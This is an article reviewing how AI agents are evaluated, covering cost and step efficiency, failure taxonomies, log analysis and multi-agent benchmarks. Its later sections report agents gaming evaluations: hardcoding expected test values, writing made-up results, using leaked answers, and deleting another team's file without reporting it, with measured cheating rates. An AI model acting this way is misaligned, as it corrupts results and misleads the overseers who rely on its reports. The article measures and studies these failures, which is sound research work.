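Removing text might save more in longer runs than in these short ones. A token stored on the first of 50 turns costs 1.25 + 49 × 0.1 = 6.15 times the ordinary input price by the end, compared with about 1.6 times in the average run here. But Weinberger and Hozez also found no saving when they tested an earlier version of their setup on long programming sessions.

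### How much the cost varies between runs

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt every SWE-bench Verified problem four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Averaging over 500 problems removes most of this variation, so it matters less for a leaderboard than for someone who wants to know what the next task will cost. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

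Token use also depends on how the task is worded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied the descriptions of SWE-bench Verified problems and found that replacing a full specification with a plain prose description raised token use by 29.7%.

Runs that cost more were not much more likely to succeed. When Bai and colleagues ranked each problem's four runs by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. This doesn't show that a spending cap is harmless, because runs that go wrong early tend to be both long and unsuccessful, so failure may cause the high cost.

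When models are compared with each other, however, those that used more tokens were generally more accurate, both in Bai and colleagues' study and on six of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. Kimi-K2 was an exception. It used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 and was the least accurate of the eight models. It also used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was under half a million.

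### Cost per success and its blind spots

Average cost per run makes an agent look good if it fails quickly. Cost per success corrects for this by spreading the cost of failed runs over the successful ones. Dong and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that benchmarks for computer-use agents report cost per attempt and per verified success, along with the prices used. Both costs would include the model's tokens, tools, the computers the agent works on and checking the result.

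Cost per success can still favour a weak agent. In the made-up example, A's cost per success is $0.25 and B's is $1.67, but A leaves 60% of the tasks undone. Suppose a person has to finish every failed task at a cost of $h$. With a cost per run of $c$ and a success rate of $s$, the average cost of getting a task done is:

$$c + (1-s)\,h$$

If $h$ is $10, this comes to $6.10 with A and $5.00 with B. B is cheaper whenever a person's work costs more than $4.50 per task. This assumes that noticing a failure costs nothing and that failures do no damage, and both assumptions favor A.

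The measure is also unstable when successes are rare. In a small experiment by Weinberger and Hozez, compression cut the cost of attempting 40 programming problems by 59%, but the model solved one problem instead of two. Its cost per success still fell by 18%. One more or one fewer success would have changed the comparison substantially.

Comparisons of time or memory have a similar problem. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, compared two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 closely monitored tasks. Both fully completed 26% of them, and OpenClaw typically took three times as long. On 18 tasks, NanoBot did at least as well while using no more time or memory. But both agents failed ten of those 18 tasks, so NanoBot's only advantage on those ten was using fewer resources.

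A benchmark can misstate an agent's costs by using the agent differently from how people would. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, which asks all its questions about a novel at once. When questions are asked this way, looking up relevant passages costs half as much as giving the model the whole book. When questions are asked one at a time, as real readers ask them, looking up passages costs less than a twentieth as much.

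### OSWorld-Human: counting the steps

Dollar costs depend on prices, but the number of steps doesn't. To judge whether an agent takes too many steps, researchers need to know how many the task requires. Abhyankar and colleagues determined this for all 369 OSWorld tasks. Two graduate students took each task's solution from its original source, often an answer in an online forum, and translated it into OSWorld's clicks and keystrokes. They checked each other's work and confirmed that every path passed the benchmark's grader. Keyboard shortcuts were allowed, but scripts mostly weren't, because ordinary users don't write them.

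Each task has two step counts. The single-action count treats every click or keystroke command as a step. The grouped count treats several actions as one step if the agent could do them all from the same screenshot, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 single actions but only 4.5 groups, so an agent that planned in groups would need far fewer model calls.

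For their efficiency score, Abhyankar and colleagues first give each successful task the ratio of human steps to agent steps, and each failed task zero:

$$\text{WES}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\,\frac{t_{\text{human}}}{t_{\text{agent}}}$$

They then multiply the result by a penalty for slow failures, where $\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average length of a failed run and $S$ is the agent's step limit:

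$$\text{WES} = \text{WES}^{+}\left(1-\frac{\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

Suppose an agent has a limit of 50 steps and attempts two tasks. It takes 10 steps to complete the first, which takes a person 5, and gives up on the second after 25. Its WES⁺ is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, and its final score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The table shows five of the 16 agents they scored, using runs that the agents' developers had published.

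| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | Score, single actions | Score, grouped actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 40.3% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.0% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o with screenshots and a text description of the screen | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% | 5.8% |

Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They got these numbers by dividing Agent S2's success rate by its two scores (41.4/15.6 and 41.4/9.6). But the scores include the penalty for slow failures, so the quotients aren't ratios of steps. For example, if Agent S2's failed runs used 30% of the step limit on average, the first figure would fall from 2.7 to about 1.9. The agents clearly took unnecessary steps, but the published scores don't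 show how many.

The score's penalty was meant to discourage wasted effort, but it mostly rewarded GPT-4o for quitting. GPT-4o completed less than a third as many tasks as InfantAgent but scored slightly higher. Its score was so close to its success rate that its failed runs must have ended after about three steps on average, unless it often needed fewer steps than a person. Some of its successes may also have been on OSWorld's impossible tasks, where giving up is the right answer.

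The penalty also depends on a limit that each developer chooses. If failed runs stop by themselves after 40 steps on average, the multiplier is 0.2 with a limit of 50 and 0.6 with a limit of 100. The score triples even though the agent's behaviour is the same. Reporting WES⁺ and the average length of failed runs separately would avoid both problems.

### Where the time goes

A step can take seconds or minutes, so Abhyankar and colleagues also timed two agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 uses a large model to plan each step and then reflect on the result. GTA1 generates several plans at once and uses a model to pick one. In both agents, a small separate model turns the plan into screen coordinates.

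| Share of time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflecting on the result, or choosing between plans | 33.6% | 22.5% |
| Finding the place to click | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Taking screenshots and acting | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Looking up earlier experience | 3.1% | none |

The agents spent almost all their time on calls to the large model and hardly any on operating the computer. Later steps took up to three times as long as early ones because the model had to read a longer history. The number of steps can be a poor guide to time. On a task to create a user account with restricted access, Agent S2 took 50 steps and over 40 minutes, while GTA1 took 54 steps and nearly twice as long. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took one agent 12 minutes, and Abhyankar and colleagues estimate that a person would need under 30 seconds.

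When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, its planner correctly decided to scroll through a list, but the smaller model misunderstood and kept clicking near the browser's tabs. The loop took 18 steps and 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Abhyankar and colleagues put GTA1's average cost at $2.43 per task, but their breakdown of its token use adds up to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or $7.87 each, so the $2.43 figure is probably wrong.

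Average step counts have since grown from under 30 in the original OSWorld to over 250 in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). If every step adds the same amount of text, going from 30 steps to 250 multiplies the input tokens by about 67. Success rates on the older tasks have become less informative. *cua-speedrun* notes that reported scores for several models now exceed the human score on OSWorld-Verified, which makes speed one of the more useful things left to compare there.

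#### Scoring missed deadlines

For some tasks, a late success is a failure. A start-up menu may disappear after a few seconds, and a confirmation link may expire. Dong and colleagues propose a measure for such cases that doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware. They count how many chances the agent has to look and act while the target is available, $R$, and on which of them it takes the right action, $r$:

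$$\text{slack} = \frac{R-r+1}{R}$$

An agent scores 0.8 if it acts on the second of five chances, 0.2 if it waits for the last one, and 0 if it misses them all.

They also propose measuring deadlines in real time, by reporting how often the agent misses one and plotting its success rate against the time allowed. With $t_i$ as the time taken on task $i$, the height of this curve at a deadline $d$ is the share of tasks that the agent completes within $d$:

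$$\text{success}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\mathbf{1}[t_i \le d]$$

With no deadline, this measure is the ordinary success rate. An agent that completes 60% of tasks within an hour but 10% within five minutes suits overnight work. One that completes 45% within an hour and 40% within five minutes would be better for a user who is waiting. Dong and colleagues haven't tested these measures on any agents. Timings are also hard to collect fairly. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard doesn't report time because its team ran hundreds of machines at once, and rate limits on model calls would have caused delays that ordinary users don't face.

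### Why published costs age quickly

An agent's success rate should stay about the same from year to year if the agent, tasks and grader don't change, but the cost of running it can change suddenly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% between its release and the writing of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper. If the price of agent C in the example fell by 80%, from $0.70 to $0.14 per task, C would join the frontier without solving any more tasks.

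Kapoor and colleagues suggest publishing the number of input and output tokens, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. This accounts for changes in a model's prices, though researchers now also need to report cached tokens separately. It doesn't help when a new model does the same work for less.

New models have quickly lowered the cost of reaching a given score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report from September, tracked the lowest such cost on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. In an example quoted in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 in mid-2026.

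These benchmarks mostly involve single questions or games, so the cost of long agent tasks may be falling at a different rate. If that cost followed the same trend, a result similar to that of the leaderboard's $1,577 run would have cost about $120 a year later. A buyer in 2026 could still learn from the leaderboard that the most expensive option is often not the best, but would need new runs to find out which agent to buy.

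## Reading run logs to find out why agents fail

To find out why a run failed, someone has to read its log (the saved trajectory), because the run's cost doesn't explain the failure. Researchers often sort failures with a failure taxonomy, a fixed list of failure types, to count them by cause. Reading logs also reveals runs that passed but shouldn't have.

### How researchers build a failure taxonomy

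Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, built a taxonomy from 170 failed runs. Of these, 39 were GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks. Another 42 came from Flash, which diagnoses faults in cloud services, and 44 from Magentic-One, a general assistant for web and file tasks. The other 45 came from two existing collections of failed runs. They worked in four steps:

1. Three annotators read runs from τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One without a list of categories. They wrote a short description of every failure, including those the agent recovered from.
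2. They merged similar descriptions into broader categories until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure.
3. They fixed the definitions and relabelled the earlier runs. They also labelled the other 45, to test whether the categories worked on runs that hadn't shaped them.
4. Three annotators labelled the same 30 runs independently, to measure how well they agreed.

Barke and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, as Fan and colleagues did for step labels. If $p_o$ is the share of runs on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance:

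$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people agree on 80 of 100 runs. With two equally common categories, they would agree on half the runs by chance, so kappa is 0.60. With nine equally common categories, chance agreement is only 11% and kappa is 0.78. Barke and colleagues' three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.87, which are very high, although 30 runs is a small sample.

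The table shows their nine categories and the number of runs in each. The counts are calculated from their published percentages, which leave one run unaccounted for.

| Main cause of the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the output of a tool | 52 |
| It departed from its instructions or a correct plan | 41 |
| It lacked information about what the user wanted | 21 |
| It invented or left out information | 17 |
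| It misunderstood the goal and made a wrong plan | 13 |
| A safety rule or access restriction blocked it | 10 |
| A system it depended on failed | 8 |
| It had no tool for the request | 6 |
| It made an invalid tool call | 1 |

These totals depend on which agents the researchers chose. Missing information caused 13 of the 39 τ-bench failures but none of Magentic-One's 44. Nine of the ten blocked runs came from Magentic-One. Such a table can show a developer what kinds of failure to look for, but not how common they will be in another agent.

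### Finding the step where a run went wrong

The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, so counting every failure would give a lot of weight to mistakes that didn't affect the outcome. Barke and colleagues therefore gave each run one category, based on its "critical failure", the earliest failure in the chain of causes from which the agent doesn't recover. In one run, Magentic-One acted as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't, and planned its next steps around the file. A content filter blocked the agent much later, at step 51, but the critical failure was the earlier mistake about the download.

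Barke and colleagues also call this step the first "unrecoverable" one, but the annotators could see only that the agent didn't recover. To show that it couldn't have recovered, they would have had to restart the run from that step many times.

Labelling took 62.5 hours, or over 20 minutes per run, so the researchers built a tool, also called AgentRx, to automate it. A language model writes checks based on the tool descriptions, the policy (if there is one) and the run so far. For example, if the agent tells a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available, one check recounts them in the shop's data. The tool applies the checks at each step and lists any violations with evidence. An LLM judge then reads the run and this list, and picks the critical step and its category.

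The table compares AgentRx with GPT-5 reading the same runs without the extra checks.

| Source of the runs | Median steps | Right step: GPT-5 alone | Right step: AgentRx | Right category: GPT-5 alone | Right category: AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
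| Existing collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

These figures slightly overstate AgentRx's performance, because Barke and colleagues tried several versions and the best version differs from one figure to the next. The high score on Flash is also largely due to the short runs, since a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time.

The reported 75% average improvement in finding the right step is relative to an earlier method from other researchers. Compared with GPT-5 alone, the average improvement in the table is about 19%.

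The errors were also concentrated in certain categories. On τ-bench, the two versions of AgentRx that Barke and colleagues analysed by category never correctly labelled a run that failed for lack of information, the most common cause of failure there. A developer who trusted those labels would have looked for the wrong cause in a third of GPT-4o's failures. AgentRx is more useful for deciding which part of a log to read first. It costs about $0.18 per run in its cheaper mode, and on τ-bench its best version missed the critical step by about four steps on average.

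### How failures change as tasks get longer

An agent may fail a long task for different reasons than a short one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

Khanal and colleagues had measured task length by how long a person would need. Wang and colleagues instead used the smallest number of actions that would complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions by this measure, however many a particular agent uses. They made tasks longer in two ways, by adding necessary steps within a task and by joining several tasks together:

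$$H_{\text{deeper}} = H_{\text{base}} + \Delta \qquad\qquad H_{\text{joined}} = \sum_i H_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the minimum number of actions, $\Delta$ is the number of added steps, and $\varepsilon$ covers any extra work needed to manage several tasks at once. Joining the headphone task to one that takes five actions, with one extra check between them, gives a task of length 14.

An LLM judge then labelled the failed runs with seven categories:

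- missing a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- building on earlier mistakes
- running into memory limits
- forgetting a constraint

Wang and colleagues found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer. They conclude that larger models alone won't be enough and that agents need better methods for planning and remembering.

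The shift is plausible, but it follows partly from how the categories are defined, since an agent can hardly forget a constraint or accumulate errors in a three-step task. The conclusion about larger models is weaker still, because a change in the mix of failures doesn't show that a better model would continue to fail in these ways. Comparing weaker and stronger models on the same long tasks would be better evidence.

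The categories are also hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues use the same example for both a misunderstood instruction and a bad plan: an agent is asked to change the permissions of all files "except those of mine" and changes every file. They allow several labels per run, but people still agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.61 on a pilot set of 40 runs. The judge's agreement with people was higher, at 0.84. That is possible if the researchers compared the judge's labels with ones people had already settled between them, but 0.61 is the better guide to how clear the categories are.

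Different taxonomies can't easily be combined either. Mazaheri and Mazaheri adopted the nine categories of Barke and colleagues' AgentRx with what they describe as minor changes in terminology. But their version includes "recovery failure", for agents that respond badly to an earlier mistake, which matches none of the original nine.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 1,634 transcripts

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* asked the same questions about every run, including the successful ones. It used Docent, a tool in which a language model (here GPT-5) reads each log and answers a question about it. The researchers refined each question into a detailed set of rules for deciding yes or no. The main analysis covered 1,634 runs on AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard.

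Three of the questions were about failures. The table shows how often the answer was yes.

| | AssistantBench: failed / successful | SciCode: failed / successful | CORE-Bench Hard: failed / successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction in the final answer | 67.0% / 44.7% | 10.5% / 0% | 62.8% / 28.1% |
| Misused a tool or had a tool call fail | 32.1% / 24.5% | 97.7% / 100% | 89.7% / 83.9% |
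| Met an obstacle in the environment | 56.4% / 2.3% | 43.8% / 28.0% | 40.3% / 10.6% |

On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard, agents broke an instruction in over 60% of failed tasks, but the kind of violation differed. On AssistantBench, the violations were mostly unsupported claims. One agent found the closest bar and asserted that it had wheelchair access without checking any source. On CORE-Bench Hard, the violations were errors in answer format, such as giving text where the task required a number. Agents also broke instructions in many successful runs, so the violations often can't have caused the failures.

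The 67.0% figure is also a little uncertain. People checked 49 of the AssistantBench runs that Docent had flagged and confirmed 87% of them. If the same rate holds for the failed runs, about 58% of them broke an instruction, plus any that Docent missed, which the team didn't measure. For CORE-Bench Hard, the team reports a human check of a different question, but not of whether runs broke an instruction.

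Obstacles in the environment included crashed browsers, missing files and software packages that the agent couldn't install. They appeared in roughly 40% or more of failed tasks on all three benchmarks, which suggests that success rates partly measure the test setup. Suppose an agent fails 70% of its tasks and met an obstacle in 40% of those failures. Removing the obstacles could raise its success rate by at most 28 percentage points, and probably less, because the agent might still fail some of those tasks for other reasons. The large difference between failed and successful runs on AssistantBench comes mostly from the definition, which counted an obstacle only if the agent never gave a final answer.

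Almost every SciCode run had a failed tool call, yet Barke and colleagues attributed only one failure in their whole collection to an invalid call. The two measures differ, but they suggest that agents usually recover from such errors. Fixing the most frequent error in the logs may therefore do little to raise the success rate.

#### Why correcting an error may not cause success

The team reports that agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed when they corrected an error during the run. Its detailed results show a narrower range, from about 1.5 times on AssistantBench and SciCode to 3 times on CORE-Bench Hard.

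This pattern could appear even if corrections made no difference, because better agents could both correct errors more often and succeed more often. Suppose a strong agent that succeeds 60% of the time and a weak one that succeeds 20% of the time each do 100 runs. The strong agent corrects an error in 80 of its runs and the weak agent in 20, but each agent's success rate is the same with or without a correction. Among the 100 runs with a correction, 48 + 4 = 52 succeed. Among the 100 without one, 12 + 16 = 28 succeed. Runs with a correction are therefore 1.9 times as likely to succeed.

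Easy tasks could have the same effect, since errors in them are easier to fix. A browser crash can also end a run before the agent can correct anything. To test for cause, the team would have had to save the state at each error, fix the error and continue the run from there, but they didn't have the resources.

The same caution applies to checking answers. Agents that verified their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, their success rate was only slightly higher, at 30% compared with 26.5% for agents that didn't verify.

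#### Faults in the test itself

Log analysis also exposed a serious error in the team's own evaluation. They had tested agents on τ-bench's airline tasks with a scaffold from the benchmark's official code, which shows the model a few worked examples before each task. Using Docent, they found that some of these examples were test tasks. They had already spent about $1,000 on the runs, but they dropped every result from this scaffold because they couldn't tell from success rates alone whether a model had solved a task or copied an example.

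Run logs showed that agents on AssistantBench received conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if agents couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents followed the scaffold's instructions and explained what they couldn't find, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

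#### Failures that all score zero

Benchmarks for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details in a failed attempt at the task.

Some of the failures in the τ-bench logs would have been expensive in real use. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100. These examples show errors that agents can make, but they come from the scaffold with the leaked tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents make such errors.

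Giving zero for declining to answer also encourages guessing, because a guess can only raise the success rate. AssistantBench told agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes obeyed so strictly that it withheld correct answers, which lowered its accuracy. Some other agents gained accuracy by guessing. When a website blocked o4-mini from reading reviews, the model answered from what it called "external knowledge".

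### Passes that shouldn't count

An agent can also pass without doing the work. In eight AssistantBench runs, agents came across the official answer, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates.

The leaderboard team describes three of the eight cases, and in two of them the agent found the answer but continued without using it. A count of agents that visited the dataset would therefore overstate the number of false passes.

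On CORE-Bench Hard, some agents reported a study's results without reproducing them:

- DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a script to run, so it wrote made-up values into the file.
- o4-mini guessed which of two scheduling methods used the most energy, based on how such methods usually behave.
- GPT-5 calculated results from the data with a different method from the one the task specified.

On SciCode, some agents wrote expected values directly into their programs to pass the tests, so the programs would give wrong results for other inputs. GPT-5's substitute calculation is less clearly cheating, since it might produce a correct result, but it doesn't show that the original study can be reproduced.

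### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those from the same test that Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

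| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Small differences are less certain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A cheating rate, like an average success rate, can hide variation between scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, as would one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario.

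Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal, the definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent was supposed to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That is a serious failure, but a different one from faking a test result, which would matter more to a researcher trying to correct a benchmark score. A buyer might care more about the deleted file.

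For the same reason, subtracting these percentages from a SWE-bench or GAIA score would not correct it. That would require knowing what share of passes on that benchmark came from cheating. The rates also may not apply to teams of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat.

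Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes the full data.

### Errors in detecting cheating

Automated log readers can miss cheating or flag honest work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where agents have to stay within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI adjusted this log reader several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found. It may still miss some cheating, so AISI treats the rates it measured as lower bounds. Every model AISI analysed sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models didn't try consistently more or less often.

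AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything forbidden. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't discuss it in their written reasoning.

False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a reader catches every cheat but also flags 1% of honest runs. If a model cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs, the reader flags those 8 and about 10 honest ones, so the measured rate is 1.8% instead of 0.8%. If a model cheats in 628 of 1,000 runs, the reader flags only about 4 honest ones. False alarms could therefore change the order of the models that cheat least, while barely affecting those that cheat most.

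NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes most false alarms. Its tool may still have missed some cases, so NIST presents its figures as what the tool detected, not as true rates.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in a set of command-line tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one, without relying on a reader's judgment. This makes models easier to compare, but the benchmark measures only how often agents take the planted shortcuts, which may be more or less often than they take those they find themselves.

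## Multi-agent systems: measuring communication and coordination

Some systems give a task to a team of agents instead of one. Often an agent called the orchestrator splits the task into parts, sends each part to another agent as a written message and combines the replies. Other teams have no orchestrator, and the agents exchange messages until they agree. Each agent usually keeps its own conversation history, so it has only the information it has looked up or received from the others. Most benchmarks grade only the team's final result, which doesn't show whether the messages helped.

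### A team in which one agent does the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give an example from PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks in the game Minecraft. The task is to make a wall out of a stone called diorite. An agent working alone needs three turns:

1. It looks up the recipe, which calls for six blocks of diorite.
2. It moves the diorite to the crafting grid.
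3. It crafts the wall.

A team with an orchestrator split this job among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, which Kim and colleagues call the only necessary step.

If one agent in a team of three builds a wall alone, the team's success rate rises by as much as if all three had been essential. To find out whether the team was worth having, researchers need to run a single agent on the same task with the same budget. They also need to run the same team without messages to find out whether communication helped. Messages can improve a team's results without making it better than a single agent, because agents that divide a task may have to exchange information that one agent working alone would already have.

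Few researchers make both comparisons. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that papers on agent teams often report gains on benchmarks designed for single agents, where almost any system can score higher by using more computing power. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, Meiklejohn (2026) lists nine benchmarks that researchers have used on teams and counts only two that were designed for them.

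### MultiAgentBench: giving marks for teamwork

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, tried to score teamwork separately from results. They built six scenarios:

- **Research:** agents with different research backgrounds write a proposal together.
- **Minecraft:** agents build a structure.
- **Database:** five agents each investigate a different possible cause of a fault.
- **Coding:** agents write a piece of software.
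- **Bargaining:** agents negotiate over shared resources.
- **Werewolf:** villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them through discussion and voting.

Each team gets a task score for its result. A language model assigns this score in the research and bargaining scenarios, and fixed rules determine it in the other four. The team also gets a coordination score and credit for milestones.

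#### Milestone credit

A language model follows the run and records which milestones the team reaches and which agents contributed to each one. With $N$ agents, $M$ milestones and $n_j$ as the number of milestones to which agent $j$ contributed:

$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j$$

Suppose four agents face eight milestones. If one agent reaches all eight alone, the score is 8/(4 × 8) = 0.25. If the agents divide the work and reach two milestones each, the score is also 0.25. It rises to 1 only if all four contribute to every milestone. The measure can therefore give the same score to a team with three idle members and a team that divides its labour efficiently.

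The score also tends to fall as teams grow. If each milestone has one contributor, a team that reaches every milestone scores 1 with one agent, 0.33 with three, 0.20 with five and 0.14 with seven. Zhu and colleagues tested these team sizes on research tasks and attributed the falling score to the growing complexity of collaboration, but the decline is not evidence that larger teams worked less well.

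#### Whether the communication score tracks success

For the coordination score, a language model reads the task, the agents' profiles and their messages, and rates the communication out of five. Communication scores zero if the agents send no messages. The model rates the planning in a similar way, and the coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20.

Zhu and colleagues call this score a good indicator of task success because, they say, the same model came top on both measures in three scenarios, but their results show this in only two. The table also gives the rank correlation between the two scores across the five models they tested, calculated from their results. A value of 1 means both scores rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

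| Scenario | Best task score | Best coordination score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.6 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | −0.5 |
| Database | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.1 |
| Coding | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.0 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 0.3 |
| Werewolf | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 |

In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score (75.0) but a task score of only 0.21 out of 100. Four of the six correlations between coordination and task scores are negative. No single correlation means much with only five models, but the pattern shows that the coordination score isn't a general guide to success. The coordination scores combine communication with planning because Zhu and colleagues don't report communication separately for every scenario.

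A teamwork score doesn't have to agree with the task score, and it would be redundant if it always did. But other evidence should then show that it measures teamwork, and here that evidence is thin. Six people rated 60 tasks, all from Werewolf, the scenario where the teamwork and task scores agree best. Zhu and colleagues put the largest gap between human and machine communication ratings at 0.38 points, but their table shows a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o mini, which got 3.61 from people and 3.00 from the machine. People ranked its communication third of the five models, while the machine ratings tied it for last.

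#### Star, chain, tree and graph

Zhu and colleagues also compared four ways of connecting the agents, using the research scenario:

- **Graph:** any agent can message any other. This had the best task score and used the fewest tokens.
- **Star:** one planner assigns all the work and collects the results. Its task score was similar to the graph's.
- **Chain:** each agent passes its work to the next. Its task score fell between those of the star and the tree.
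- **Tree:** a top planner directs lower planners, who direct the other agents. This had the lowest task and coordination scores and used a lot of tokens.

Writing a proposal benefits from an open exchange of ideas, so this ranking may not apply to work that must be done in a fixed order. New results from the benchmark may also not be comparable with the 2025 ones. MASEval, a software library for testing agent teams, uses a copy of MultiAgentBench with bugs fixed and lists the Minecraft scenario as untested.

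### MAST: how many failures arise between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. To build it, six experts read 150 run logs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five systems and described the failures they saw. Then, in each of three rounds, three experts independently labelled five logs, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high but comes from at most 15 logs. It was 0.79 on two systems that hadn't been used to develop the taxonomy.

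OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. When tested against human annotators, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. The table shows each category's share of the failures in the collection.

| Category | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
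| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The collection has 1,642 runs. More than a third of them come from one system, AG2, so the shares partly reflect how AG2 fails. In a more balanced set of 210 runs, 30 from each of seven systems, failures between agents made up 36.9% of all failures.

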